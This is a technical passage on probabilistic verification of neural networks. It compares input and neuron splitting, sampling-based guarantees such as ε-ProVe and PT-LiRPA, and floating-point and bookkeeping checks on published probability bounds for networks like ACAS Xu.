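After a neuron split, PREMAP can also use the fixed sign to improve the rest of the calculation. In the branch where z ≤ 0, it adds β·z to the lower bound, with β ≥ 0. The added term can't be positive there, so the bound remains valid. The term also changes the coefficients in the backward substitution, and a good choice of β can cancel terms that would otherwise need loose lines.

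Zhang and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with six layers of 100 neurons, aiming to cover 75% of the correctly classified inputs around an image. When each pixel could change by up to 0.07, adding the β terms reduced the number of polytopes from 247 to 40 and the time from 131 to 29 seconds. When each pixel could change by up to 0.09, adding them raised coverage from 17% to 75%.

The paper's description of neuron splits has a gap. For a deep neuron, the true dividing surface is curved, so PREMAP replaces it with a flat one. The paper allows any linear function between the neuron's lower and upper bounds to define this flat surface. The resulting polytopes don't overlap, but inputs can end up on the wrong side, where the branch's bounds on f aren't valid.

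In the earlier example, the neuron's input is w = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) - 0.2. Suppose the network's output is f(x) = 0.1 - ReLU(w). The lower bound on w is -0.2 everywhere, so a cut based on this bound assigns the entire square to the branch where w is negative. The program would then set ReLU(w) to 0 and declare the whole square safe, although f(x) is negative wherever x1 + x2 is above 1.3. Splitting first-layer neurons before later ones avoids this error, and so do BaB-prob's separate conditions for its lower and upper bounds.

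The samples that guide PREMAP's splits can't make a polytope wrong, but the published verification algorithm also uses volumes estimated by sampling to decide whether the required share of inputs is safe. A sound answer would need exact volumes or guaranteed lower bounds on them.

Because PREMAP supports both kinds of split, it allows a more direct comparison than BaB-prob and PV do. Zhang and colleagues ran both on three control networks with a target of 75% coverage:

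| Task | Inputs | Polytopes, input splits | Polytopes, neuron splits | Time, input splits | Time, neuron splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 8 | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 8 | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Input splitting needed far fewer polytopes than neuron splitting on all three tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that one cut along an input can make several neurons stable at once, while a neuron split deals with one neuron at a time. But choosing the best input to cut takes extra computation, and on the landing task neuron splitting was faster despite producing almost four times as many polytopes. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, and testing a cut along each one can exceed a graphics processor's memory, so Zhang and colleagues used neuron splits for their image classifier.

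## Adding random samples, and what the guarantee then means

Input splitting and neuron splitting can both leave much of the probability undecided when time runs out. A program can instead run the network on random inputs and count the violations. This needs no regions or bound propagation, but the resulting bounds hold only with a stated confidence.

### Plain sampling

Suppose a program draws N independent inputs from the input distribution, and a share p̂ of them violates the property. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to this share:

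P(|p̂ - p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(-2·N·ε²)

If δ is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer, a margin of ε therefore takes

N = ln(2/δ) / (2·ε²)

samples. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is about 18,400. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula.

The number of samples needed grows much faster as the margin shrinks than as the confidence rises. Compared with 95% confidence, 99.9% takes about twice as many samples, and δ = 10⁻¹² takes about eight times as many. Reducing the margin by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many.

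For small networks, even millions of samples take little time. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, ran the ACAS Xu network N2,1 on a million random inputs in 0.6 seconds, and about 0.75% of the inputs violated property 2. With 99.9% confidence, the true rate is within 0.2 percentage points of that figure. PV's bounds for a similar network, N4,3, hold with certainty, but they were still 0.63 percentage points apart after an hour.

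The confidence level describes the procedure, not a particular result. If many people each run one analysis at 99.9% confidence, at most about one in a thousand should get wrong bounds. Someone who repeats the analysis until the result looks good loses this guarantee.

### Rare violations

If violations are rare, most samples show only that the network is usually safe. The chance of seeing no violation in N samples is (1 - p)^N. If none turns up, then with confidence 1 - δ,

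p ≤ ln(1/δ) / N, approximately

About 3 million random samples without a violation show with 95% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶. Estimating a p of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million samples, because it requires about 100 violations.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) uses adaptive multi-level splitting for such cases. This method approaches the violations through a series of falling thresholds for f(x) and, despite its name, doesn't divide the input space into boxes. If a tenth of all inputs fall below the first threshold, a tenth of those fall below the second, and so on, the probability of falling below the sixth is 10⁻⁶. At each step, the program keeps the samples below the threshold and generates new ones by making small random moves from them.

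The method can estimate very small probabilities with a reasonable amount of computation. However, the samples are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the result. The program can also miss a small group of violations if f(x) doesn't noticeably fall across the inputs around it.

### Sampling only the undecided part

Li and colleagues use samples only to guide the cuts. Samples can also estimate what the proof has left open. If q is the share of the undecided mass that violates the property, then

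p = V + U·q

The violating mass V and the undecided mass U are known exactly, so only q needs an estimate. The program picks an undecided region with a chance proportional to its probability, draws an input from that region, and runs the network on it. If a share q̂ of N such inputs violates the property, then with confidence 1 - δ,

V + U·(q̂ - ε) ≤ p ≤ V + U·(q̂ + ε)

where ε is Hoeffding's margin for N samples. The margin for p is only U·ε.

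For the small example, the grid with side 1/16 gives V = 0.141 and U = 0.074. With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.043. If 530 of the samples violate the property, p is between 0.177 and 0.183, a margin of 0.003 on either side. Plain sampling has a margin of 0.043 with 1,000 samples and would need about 180,000 to reach 0.003.

A sound interval of the same width requires reducing U from 0.074 to about 0.006. This takes about 12 times as many boxes along the boundary when the network has two inputs, and about 18,000 times as many when it has five. Sampling the undecided part takes 1,000 samples in both cases.

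The same idea reduces the number of samples needed when violations are rare. If V is 0 and none of N samples from the undecided part violates the property, p is at most about U·ln(1/δ)/N. With U = 0.01, showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes 30,000 samples instead of 3 million.

The samples must be new, because reusing the ones that guided the program's cuts can bias the estimate. The program should also fix the number of samples in advance or account for checking the result several times.

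This is a form of stratified sampling, a standard technique in statistics. PV and the regression-tree method already produce everything needed for it, but Boetius et al. and Li et al. report only the sound interval, whose width is U.

For N4,3, PV had reduced U to 1.65% after one minute. Drawing 1,000 random samples from the undecided part would then give p to within 0.07 percentage points at 95% confidence, a much narrower interval than PV's after an hour. But 3.7 million samples from the whole input space would give the same precision, and would take about two seconds at the speed measured for N2,1. Sampling the undecided part is therefore mainly useful to someone who wants sound bounds anyway, or whose network is slow to run.

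### Accepting a region when all its samples agree

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues' program, ε-ProVe, uses samples to decide the regions themselves. For each region, it draws n inputs uniformly and runs the network on them:

- If f(x) is at least 0 for all of them, the program accepts the region as safe.
- If f(x) is below 0 for all of them, it accepts the region as violating.
- Otherwise, it cuts the region in two, unless the region has already reached the minimum size.

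The guarantee comes from a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose that less than a share R of a region is safe. Each sample is then safe with a probability below R, so the chance that all n samples are safe is below R^n. A region that passes the test is therefore at least R safe with confidence

1 - R^n

For R = 0.995 and 99.9% confidence, n is ln(0.001)/ln(0.995), or about 1,380.

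This test can accept regions that no sound method could. In the small example, the strip where x2 is at most 0.41 contains a violating triangle with an area of 0.00005, so PV has to keep splitting the strip. With 3,500 samples, ε-ProVe accepts the whole strip about 65% of the time. Accepting it adds only 0.00005 to the error in p.

Marzari and colleagues used 3,500 samples per region in their experiments:

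| Network | Inputs | Safe regions | Accepted as safe | Reference value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network 1 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Random network 2 | 2 | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s |
| ACAS Xu N2,1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu N3,3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

The reference values for the two random networks are exact counts. The others come from a million plain samples, which took about half a second per network.

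ε-ProVe bounds p less efficiently than plain sampling. For N2,1, it drew at least 8.6 million samples in the regions it accepted as safe. The same number of plain samples would estimate p to within 0.07 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. Unlike plain sampling, ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are.

Marzari and colleagues also give a guarantee on how much of the safe set the program finds, but it doesn't cover these experiments. The guarantee requires every region to cover more than a fraction 1 - R of the input space. With R = 0.995, there could be at most 199 regions, far fewer than the 2,462 regions for N2,1.

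### What the guarantee on many regions requires

If each accepted region may be wrong with probability 0.1%, a result with 1,000 regions probably contains an error. For all m regions to hold together with confidence 1 - δ, each test may fail with a probability of only about δ/m:

n = ln(δ/m) / ln(R)

For 1,000 regions and 99.9% confidence, this is about 2,760 samples per region, only twice as many as for a single region.

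In Marzari and colleagues' theorem, m can be either the number of regions returned or an upper limit on the number of splits. The first choice isn't safe in general, because every test of a bad region is a chance to accept it by mistake. Suppose a program accepts 1,000 safe regions but also tests a million regions where slightly more than 0.5% of the inputs violate the property. With 2,760 samples, each of these million regions has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is more than 60%, not the 0.1% calculated with m = 1,000.

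The count must therefore include every region tested and have a limit set in advance. This adds few samples, because n grows only with the logarithm of m. In the experiments, a region could result from at most 18 successive cuts, which allows up to 524,287 regions. Covering all of them takes about 4,000 samples per region instead of 3,500.

The bound on p also has to allow for violations inside accepted regions. If S' and V' are the probabilities of the regions accepted as safe and as violating, then for uniform inputs

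R·V' ≤ p ≤ 1 - R·S'

For N2,1, the upper bound is 3.02%, not the 2.53% obtained by treating the accepted regions as wholly safe. The difference cannot exceed 0.5 percentage points, but that is more than three times the true violation rate of N4,9. For N3,3, the samples show only that at most 0.5% of the inputs violate the property. Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, a sound verifier, to confirm that none do.

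### PV against ε-ProVe

Boetius and colleagues ran both programs on the same computer, using property 2. The table compares their upper bounds on p:

| Network | Exact rate | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | ε-ProVe | ε-ProVe's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 2.92% | 2.26% | 3.61% | 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 3.31% | 1.55% | 0.73% | 20 s |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 4.13% | 3.10% | 4.52% | 57 s |

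PV's bounds are certain, while those from ε-ProVe hold with 99.9% confidence. PV nevertheless computed a tighter bound in less time on 13 of the 36 networks, including N4,3 and N5,8.

If the ε-ProVe figures were calculated by counting accepted regions as wholly safe, the correction for R applies to them too. The bound for N4,9 would then rise from 0.73% to 1.23%, which is still lower than PV's bound after a minute.

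These results show that giving up certainty doesn't automatically save time. ε-ProVe needs thousands of network runs for every region, while CROWN can decide a region with a single bound calculation. But in the other 23 cases PV was slower, gave looser bounds, or both, and plain sampling would probably have beaten both programs.

### Random halving

The 2023 paper in which Marzari and colleagues introduced exact counting also contains a statistical method, CountingProVe. It counts the violations in one small, randomly chosen region and scales up the result:

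1. Try to count the violations in the current region exactly, with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If time runs out, sample some violating inputs and cut the region at their median along one input.
3. Keep one of the two halves, chosen by a coin flip, and return to step 1.
4. Once a count succeeds after s cuts, multiply the violating mass found by 2^s.

Each final region is chosen with probability 2^-s, which cancels the factor 2^s. The average result is therefore p, however badly the program places the cuts.

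A single result can still be far too high. In the small example, a cut at x1 = 0.82 puts about half of the violating mass on each side, so both sides give an estimate close to 0.18. A cut at x1 = 0.5 leaves 0.005 on one side and 0.175 on the other, so the estimate is either 0.01 or 0.35.

To get a lower bound, the program multiplies each estimate by 2^-β, where β is a small positive number, so that the average becomes 2^-β·p. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. The reduced estimate is therefore above p with a probability of at most 2^-β. The program repeats the procedure t times and reports the smallest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are. The confidence is therefore at least

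1 - 2^(-β·t)

Marzari and colleagues use β = 0.02 and t = 350, which gives 99.2% confidence. Setting β = 1 and t = 7 would give the same confidence but halve every estimate, while β = 0.02 reduces each one by only 1.4%. However, more repetitions make it more likely that unbalanced cuts will produce a very low estimate. If every repetition cut the small example at 0.5, the lower bound would almost certainly be about 0.01.

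For the upper bound, the program estimates the safe probability in the same way and subtracts the result from 1. Marzari and colleagues give the interval the same confidence as each bound alone. But either bound can fail, so the proof supports only 98.4% confidence that both hold. About 383 repetitions would raise this to 99%.

On a random network with two inputs and a true violation rate of 20.78%, CountingProVe returned an interval from 19.7% to 22.6% in 42 minutes, while the exact count took almost four hours. On five ACAS Xu networks, the intervals were 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points wide after about four hours each. The interval for N2,1 was 0.45% to 5.01%. Plain sampling gives a narrower interval, about 0.55% to 0.95%, in less than a second and with higher confidence.

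In principle, CountingProVe has an advantage when violations are very rare. Its lower bound depends on ratios, so the confidence doesn't fall as p gets smaller. But the program still has to find violations to place its cuts well.

### Sampling the ranges of neurons

Bound propagation often puts loose limits on each neuron's input in deep networks. PT-LiRPA, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses samples to tighten them. It runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the smallest and largest values at each neuron. CROWN or another standard method then uses these values as limits when drawing its lines.

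The sampled range always lies inside the true range, so it can miss some inputs. PT-LiRPA therefore widens it with a formula from extreme value theory, which estimates how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sample. If Y1 and Y2 are the two smallest values, the program lowers the limit by

(Y2 - Y1) / ((1 - δ)^(-a) - 1)

Here δ is the acceptable probability of error, and the program estimates a from the spread of the smallest samples. If a region contains m neurons, all their limits hold simultaneously with confidence 1 - 2·m·δ.

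In a toy network with two inputs, the true minimum of the output is -33. CROWN gives a lower bound of -42, and PT-LiRPA improves it to -34.9. In the main experiments, the 350,000 samples add less than a second in total to certifying a network.

The guarantee is weaker than it seems, for several reasons:

- The correction can be too small. When Marzari and colleagues applied it directly to the toy network's output, it gave a maximum of 18.83, although the true maximum is 18.89.
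- For large samples, the exponent in the formula should be -1/a, not -a. The neuron in the small example has a = 2, because the share of inputs within a distance y of its minimum grows with y². With δ = 1%, the published formula misses this minimum about 4% of the time.
- Many neurons require a tiny δ. The corrections averaged 8% to 10% of the smallest sampled value with δ = 0.01 per neuron. For 1,000 neurons to hold together with 99% confidence, δ must be 0.000005, which makes each correction about 2,000 times as large.
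- The stated confidence counts neurons but not regions. The program estimates new ranges after every split, and each of them can also be wrong.

Marzari and colleagues compared the average radius within which an image classifier provably keeps its classification:

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.03566 | 0.0556 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.03112 | 0.03524 | 0.06652 |
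| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 neurons | 0.00241 | 0.00264 | 0.00874 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00198 | 0.00209 | 0.00471 |

The percentages for these radii mean different things. PROVEN proves that at most 0.01% of the noise changes the classification, while PT-LiRPA has a stated confidence of at least 99% that no input within the radius changes it. The PROVEN values also come from its original paper, so the two methods may have been tested on different images.

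Marzari and colleagues added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading yes-or-no verifier, and tested it on competition problems. On 72 image problems, the addition cut the number left unsolved from two to zero and the total time from 1,554 to 409 seconds. On another 24, it cut the number unsolved from six to zero and the time from 1,430 to 426 seconds. PT-LiRPA classified all eight newly solved problems as safe, but no sound verifier in the test confirmed these answers. On ACAS Xu, it saved only about ten seconds and solved no additional problems.

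A program for bounding p could use the same lines to decide regions sooner. S and V would then be statistical, and their confidence level would have to cover every neuron in every region.

### Boxes from random forests

RF-ProVe tries to describe the safe inputs with as few boxes as possible. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026) start by running the network on 20,000 random inputs. They then train many small decision trees on different random selections of these inputs. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and any box that contains only safe samples becomes a candidate.

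The program then tests each candidate on 1,379 new samples and accepts it if all of them are safe. It adds boxes from more trees until they cover enough of the safe set, and it estimates this coverage by sampling.

The table shows the number of regions and the running time for each method. The target was to cover 90% of the safe set on the first and last tasks, and 75% on the other two:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
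|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS) | 15 in 12.8 s | 122 in 0.65 s | 15 in 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 66 in 32 s | 72 in 2 s | 22 in 4.5 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97 in 85 s | 440 in 12 s | 42 in 59 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 1,002 in 656 s | 4,929 in 260 s | 136 in 66 s |

On the last task, only RF-ProVe reached its target. PREMAP covered 78.7% of the safe set and ε-ProVe 85.0%. At most 0.3% of the volume accepted by RF-ProVe was unsafe, while PREMAP's regions contain no unsafe inputs.

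The new samples make a large difference on the landing task. Without this test, 3.5% of the accepted volume was unsafe, and the program returned 190 boxes instead of 42. On the pole-balancing task, the test only reduced the unsafe share from 0.39% to 0.3%.

The measured errors are lower than the 0.5% limit, but the proof doesn't fully support that limit because the program doesn't take more samples when there are more boxes. With 136 boxes at 99.9% confidence each, the chance of at least one error could be about 13%, even before counting the rejected candidates.

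It also accepts a box without new samples if the box already contains at least 1,379 training samples. The tree chose the box because those samples were safe, so they aren't an independent test. Overlapping boxes can also increase the violating share. If two boxes share the same safe part but each has a separate violating region that makes up 0.5% of its volume, almost 1% of their combined volume violates the property.

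### When certainty is worth its cost

Boetius and colleagues prefer sound bounds for critical applications such as medicine and autonomous flight. But sampling can make the chance of a wrong answer extremely small with little computation, so high stakes alone are not a sufficient reason to choose sound bounds over sampling.

Proofs have a clear advantage when a property must hold without exception, because they can show that p is exactly 0. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second for a year, or about 315 million decisions. With a violation probability of 10⁻⁶ per decision, about 315 of them would violate the property. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of violations in a year is below one, a tester needs about 945 million samples without a violation. This would take about ten minutes for an ACAS Xu network, but 11 days for a network that takes a millisecond per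 input.

Certainty is also useful when the input distribution may change. A region that PV has proved safe is safe under every distribution, so a user only has to recompute the probabilities of the boxes. A region accepted by ε-ProVe may contain a few inputs that violate the property, and a new distribution could concentrate on them. These inputs also matter when a system relies on the network inside the safe regions and switches to a backup elsewhere, because the system could rely on the network where it fails.

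Plain sampling is usually enough for comparing networks or tracking progress during training. With a million samples per network, it would very probably rank N4,9, N4,3 and N5,8 correctly in about two seconds, while PV needed up to an hour per network to prove the ranking.

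## Checking a reported bound

The proof that p lies between V and V + U assumes that the regions cover every input, that the arithmetic is exact and that no part of the calculation is an estimate. Published results don't always meet these assumptions. A reader can often check them from the published numbers or with a short test, without repeating the whole computation.

### Missing probability

A program may start from a finite box even though the inputs are unbounded, or discard very low-probability regions to save time. Both shortcuts are harmless if the program treats the missing part as undecided.

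Li and colleagues discard regions with a probability below 10⁻⁵ for ACAS Xu and below 10⁻³ for the rocket lander. Their bounds remain valid because the upper bound on the safe probability, 1 - V, includes the probability of these regions and of the tails outside the starting box.

Discarding undecided regions and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to total 1 can make a reported bound wrong. In the small example, f(x) = 0.4 - ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1), the grid with side 1/8 has 49 safe, 6 violating and 9 undecided boxes. If a program discards the undecided boxes because each has a probability of only 1/64, and rescales the other 55, it reports that p is exactly 6/55, or 10.9%. The true value is 18%, and the discarded boxes contain almost half of that probability.

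Rescaling is legitimate if the question concerns only inputs inside the starting box. If the box leaves out a probability τ, and the violation probability for inputs inside it is between a and b, then for all inputs

(1 - τ)·a ≤ p ≤ (1 - τ)·b + τ

For their tests on toy networks, Wang and Tsiotras restricted the Gaussian noise to a ball that contains 99.7% of its probability. A proof that the property holds with probability 95% inside the ball guarantees only 0.997 × 0.95, or 94.7%, for the full Gaussian.

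Tran and colleagues report that their starting box for ACAS Xu has probability 98.6574%. This equals 0.9973⁵, the probability that five independent Gaussian inputs all fall within three standard deviations of their means. They add the remaining 1.34% to their upper bound for the full distribution, as the formula requires.

Li and colleagues say their starting box holds more than 99.999% of the probability, but their results suggest that they used a smaller one. In their tables for ACAS Xu and its tanh imitations, the undecided mass never falls below 1.35%, just above the 1.34% that lies outside a box cut off at three standard deviations. The bounds are valid either way, but splitting inside such a box cannot bring U below 1.34%.

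Tran and colleagues' results for network N1,7 and another of the ACAS Xu properties show a loss of probability. Their exact run found that every input in the box violates the property, with a total probability of 98.6574%. A faster run, which dropped sets with a probability below 10⁻⁵, put the violating probability inside the same box between 98.4972% and 98.5307%. The faster run's upper bound is therefore missing at least 0.12 percentage points. It may leave out some of the dropped sets, or the probabilities of individual sets may be inaccurate.

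A program can detect such losses by calculating U as the sum of the undecided, discarded and cut-off parts, then checking that S + V + U = 1. The check is useless if the program calculates U as 1 - S - V, because the sum is then always 1.

### Rounding in the network

The floating-point errors that Boetius and colleagues leave out of PV affect both the verifier and the network it describes. At the corner (1, 0.4) of the small example, f is exactly 0. In ordinary double precision, however, the result depends on the order of the additions:

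0.4 - ((1 + 0.4) - 1) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶
0.4 - ((1 - 1) + 0.4) = 0

If the property requires f > 0, as in BaB-prob, this input satisfies the property with the first order and violates it with the second.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network computed in exact real arithmetic and bounding the network as it runs, with rounding. They built image classifiers whose behavior depends on the computing environment and tested eight verifiers on them, some in several configurations. Every verifier, including β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound, missed the harmful behavior in at least some of the networks. Since the networks were designed to mislead verifiers, the test doesn't show how often rounding matters in ordinary ones.

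The usual remedy is outward rounding. After each operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the interval always contains the exact real-number value. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the running network's output if the verifier and the network use the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order differs, the output may fall outside the interval. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't solve this, because its bounds still apply to the real-number network.

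The order is often hard to determine because it can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Reproducible libraries can keep the order constant, but *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point network computations, notes that they are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work.

A safety margin avoids the need to know the order of addition. Let η be a proven limit on the difference between the running network's output and f(x). The verifier then counts a region as safe only if its lower bound is at least η, and as violating only if its upper bound is below -η. Standard error analysis gives such limits for any order of addition. For a neuron with 50 inputs in single precision, the error is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the absolute values of its terms. Later layers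 can amplify this error, so η must also account for that. If a network amplifies rounding errors strongly, η becomes large and many regions correctly stay undecided.

For an ordinary network, the margin changes the bound very little. In the small example, the probability that f(x) is within η of 0 is 1.2·η, which is about 0.00001 for η = 10⁻⁵. Rounding therefore matters most when the reported p is exactly 0 or extremely small, or when the network comes from someone the user doesn't trust.

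*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) uses another method for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. The system rounds its inputs to a grid before they reach the network, so a tester can run the network on every grid point. If the tester uses the deployed software and hardware, and the results are repeatable, the outputs already include any rounding errors in the network's computation. Adding up the probabilities of the violating grid points would then give p for the deployed system.

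The verifier's own code can also contain mistakes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites a robustness certifier whose developers formally proved it correct, and a verifier designed to be sound for floating-point networks. Region-splitting programs could get some of the same protection by saving their decided regions for a small, separate checker. Without repeating the search, the checker would confirm that the regions don't overlap, recompute each bound with outward rounding, and return to U any region it can't confirm.

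### Rounding in the sums

Adding up the regions' probabilities also introduces rounding errors. Suppose S has reached 0.5 in single precision, and the program adds a million regions with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁸ each. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so each addition is rounded up and increases S by that amount. S rises to about 0.56 instead of 0.54, and the upper bound on p is 2 percentage points too low.

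In double precision, rounding error over ten million additions changes the total by at most about 10⁻⁹. If the inputs are uniform and continuous and every cut is at a midpoint, each region's probability is a power of ½, and the sums are exact as long as no region results from more than 53 successive cuts.

In other cases, the bounds are certain only if the program rounds each region's probability and the running totals S and V down, and rounds 1 - S up. Gaussian inputs also require an implementation of the error function with guaranteed error limits, because standard libraries return an approximation.

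### Samples behind a result presented as certain

A method's soundness proof can be valid even if the program that produced the results estimated one of the steps. For example, BaB-prob's proof assumes exact probabilities for its polytopes, but its experiments estimated them from random samples. Tran notes that a program can either compute or estimate the probability that a system meets a ProbStar specification, so readers can't tell from the method's name which kind of result they have.

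A reported bound may rest on an unstated estimate if the description of the experiments gives a sample size or a confidence level. The same is true if the method uses probabilities of polytopes over many inputs, since these rarely have a usable formula. Results that change with the random seed are weaker evidence, because some programs use samples only to choose where to split the input space.

It helps to ask whether the bound would still hold if every sample had been misleading. The bound from Li and colleagues' regression trees would, but ε-ProVe's depends on its samples. Such a bound can still be useful, but it must be reported with its confidence level.

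### Comparing the bound with random samples

The first test is to run the network on random inputs from the stated distribution. With about 72,500 samples, the chance that the share of violations differs from p by more than 0.01 is one in a million. If the reported interval lies further than 0.01 from this share, there is almost certainly a mistake. The 10.9% from the rescaled grid would fail this test, because about 18% of the samples would violate the property.

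The tester should write the property again from its description. If the test reuses the verifier's formula for f(x), a mistake in that formula affects both results and they still agree. The test should also run the network as deployed, so it can expose differences caused by rounding.

Wang and Tsiotras checked their programs this way on 60 problems with toy networks. Their reference values came from the toolbox in *SAVER* (2024) and were accurate to within 0.1 percentage points with more than 99.99% confidence, which requires about 5 million samples by Hoeffding's inequality. PV and both versions of BaB-prob gave the right answer every time. A method based on semidefinite programming answered "false" on all 60 problems, although 49 of the statements were true. Wang and Tsiotras point out that this doesn't make it unsound by their definition, which concerns only "true" answers, but a user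 who took "false" as proof that a statement was false would have been wrong 49 times.

Passing the test is weak evidence if the reported interval is wide or violations are rare. For very small probabilities, the number of violations is more informative than Hoeffding's margin. Tran and colleagues' exact run on N1,6 with property 2 gave a violation probability of 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ inside the box. They also drew 10 million samples, which should have contained about 90 violations, but the share they report, 4 × 10⁻⁷, corresponds to four.

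The exact figure implies 90 violations in 10 million samples, but the sample contained only four. Hoeffding's margin for that many samples is about 0.0004 at 95% confidence, which is too wide to reveal the discrepancy. Still, chance can't plausibly explain it. The exact figure is a sum over 80,621 violating sets with an average probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, so errors in these tiny probabilities are one possible cause. The samples may also have come from a different distribution. Tran and colleagues don't explain the difference.

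The two figures must also describe the same quantity. For N1,7, the samples gave a violation probability of 1, while the exact run gave 0.986574. These results are consistent because all the samples came from inside the box, which holds 98.6574% of the probability.

### Combining two intervals

If two intervals for the same problem are both sound, each contains the true probability p, so they must overlap, and the overlap is also a sound interval. If two reported intervals don't overlap, at least one is wrong. The problem is the same only if the network, the property and the input distribution all match, including how the distribution's tails are treated.

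Li and colleagues give two intervals for N1,6's violation probability, one from regression trees and one from ProbStar. If both are correct, the probability is in their overlap, between 0.28% and 1.53%. Li and colleagues ran both programs themselves, presumably with the same inputs, but don't state the mean and standard deviation they used for ACAS Xu.

Tran and colleagues' own results for N1,6 cast doubt on the lower bound:

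| Calculation | Bounds on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| Regression trees (Li and colleagues) | 0.00% to 1.53% |
| ProbStar (run by Li and colleagues) | 0.28% to 6.63% |
| ProbStar, exact (Tran and colleagues) | 0.0009% to 1.34% |
| ProbStar, dropping sets below 10⁻⁵ (Tran and colleagues) | 0.0004% to 6.73% |

All four intervals overlap, so they pass the test. But the third reaches 1.34% only because it includes the probability outside the box. Inside the box, the exact run gave a violation probability of 0.0009%, about 300 times less than the 0.28% in the second row. If both runs used the same box and distribution, their results contradict each other. The samples also count against the higher figure, since only four of the 10 million were violations and 0.28% would have produced about 28,000.

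Li and colleagues may have used a different distribution from Tran and colleagues, or one of the ProbStar results may be wrong. Until someone repeats the calculation with a stated distribution, users should not accept 0.28% as a lower bound. The upper bound of 1.53% comes from the regression trees alone, so this doubt doesn't affect it. If the starting box did end at three standard deviations, almost nine tenths of the 1.53% is probability outside the box. Lowering the bound much further would then require a larger box rather than more splitting.
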